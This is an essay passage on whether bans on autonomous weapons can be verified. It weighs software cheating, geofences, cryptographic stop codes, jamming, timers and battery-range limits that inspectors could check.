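Sceptics of such treaties argue that a state could show inspectors one version of its software and save another for war. Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to conceal. In a later piece, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that records, routine inspections and each state's own intelligence would together make cheating too risky to be worthwhile.

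Their reply is fairly convincing for a new kind of weapon, such as a swarm that coordinates its own attacks, but much weaker for geofences. A drone that can find and hit targets inside a boundary can usually do the same outside it, so removing the boundary needs little development and perhaps no test flights that a satellite could detect.

Another possible reply is that some agreements work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the Biological Weapons Convention, which also lacks formal verification, as notoriously violated. Whether states comply probably depends largely on what they could gain by cheating. An army loses little by giving up blinding lasers, but obeying a geofence may prevent it from attacking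 an enemy's launchers.

### A stop the enemy could use

The other common objection is that no army will field a weapon its enemy might be able to switch off. The United States, for instance, fits destruct systems to ballistic missiles for test flights but not to the missiles it deploys. An enemy who stole the codes for such a system could disarm a whole force in minutes.

Cryptography partly answers this objection. If each weapon accepts only its own secret code, an enemy can't realistically guess the code, and stealing one code stops only one weapon. But a spy might steal the whole list. An enemy can also stop a weapon without a code by jamming its link, if the weapon halts when it loses that link.

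A timer avoids both problems because it doesn't need a receiver. It should run on the weapon's internal clock, since a spoofer could feed the weapon a false time through its satellite receiver. But nobody can recall the weapon early. If a ceasefire begins an hour after launch and the timer runs for six hours, the weapon remains dangerous for another five.

A software timer could also be changed secretly, which is harder to do with a battery of limited capacity. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second for 30 minutes can't get more than 27 kilometres from its launch point in still air, whatever software it runs. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code by measuring the battery's capacity and the drone's power use in flight. They would have to watch for larger batteries, and the area the drone can reach moves with the launch site. A battery limit is much cruder than a geofence,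 but a state would have to change the hardware of every drone to break it.
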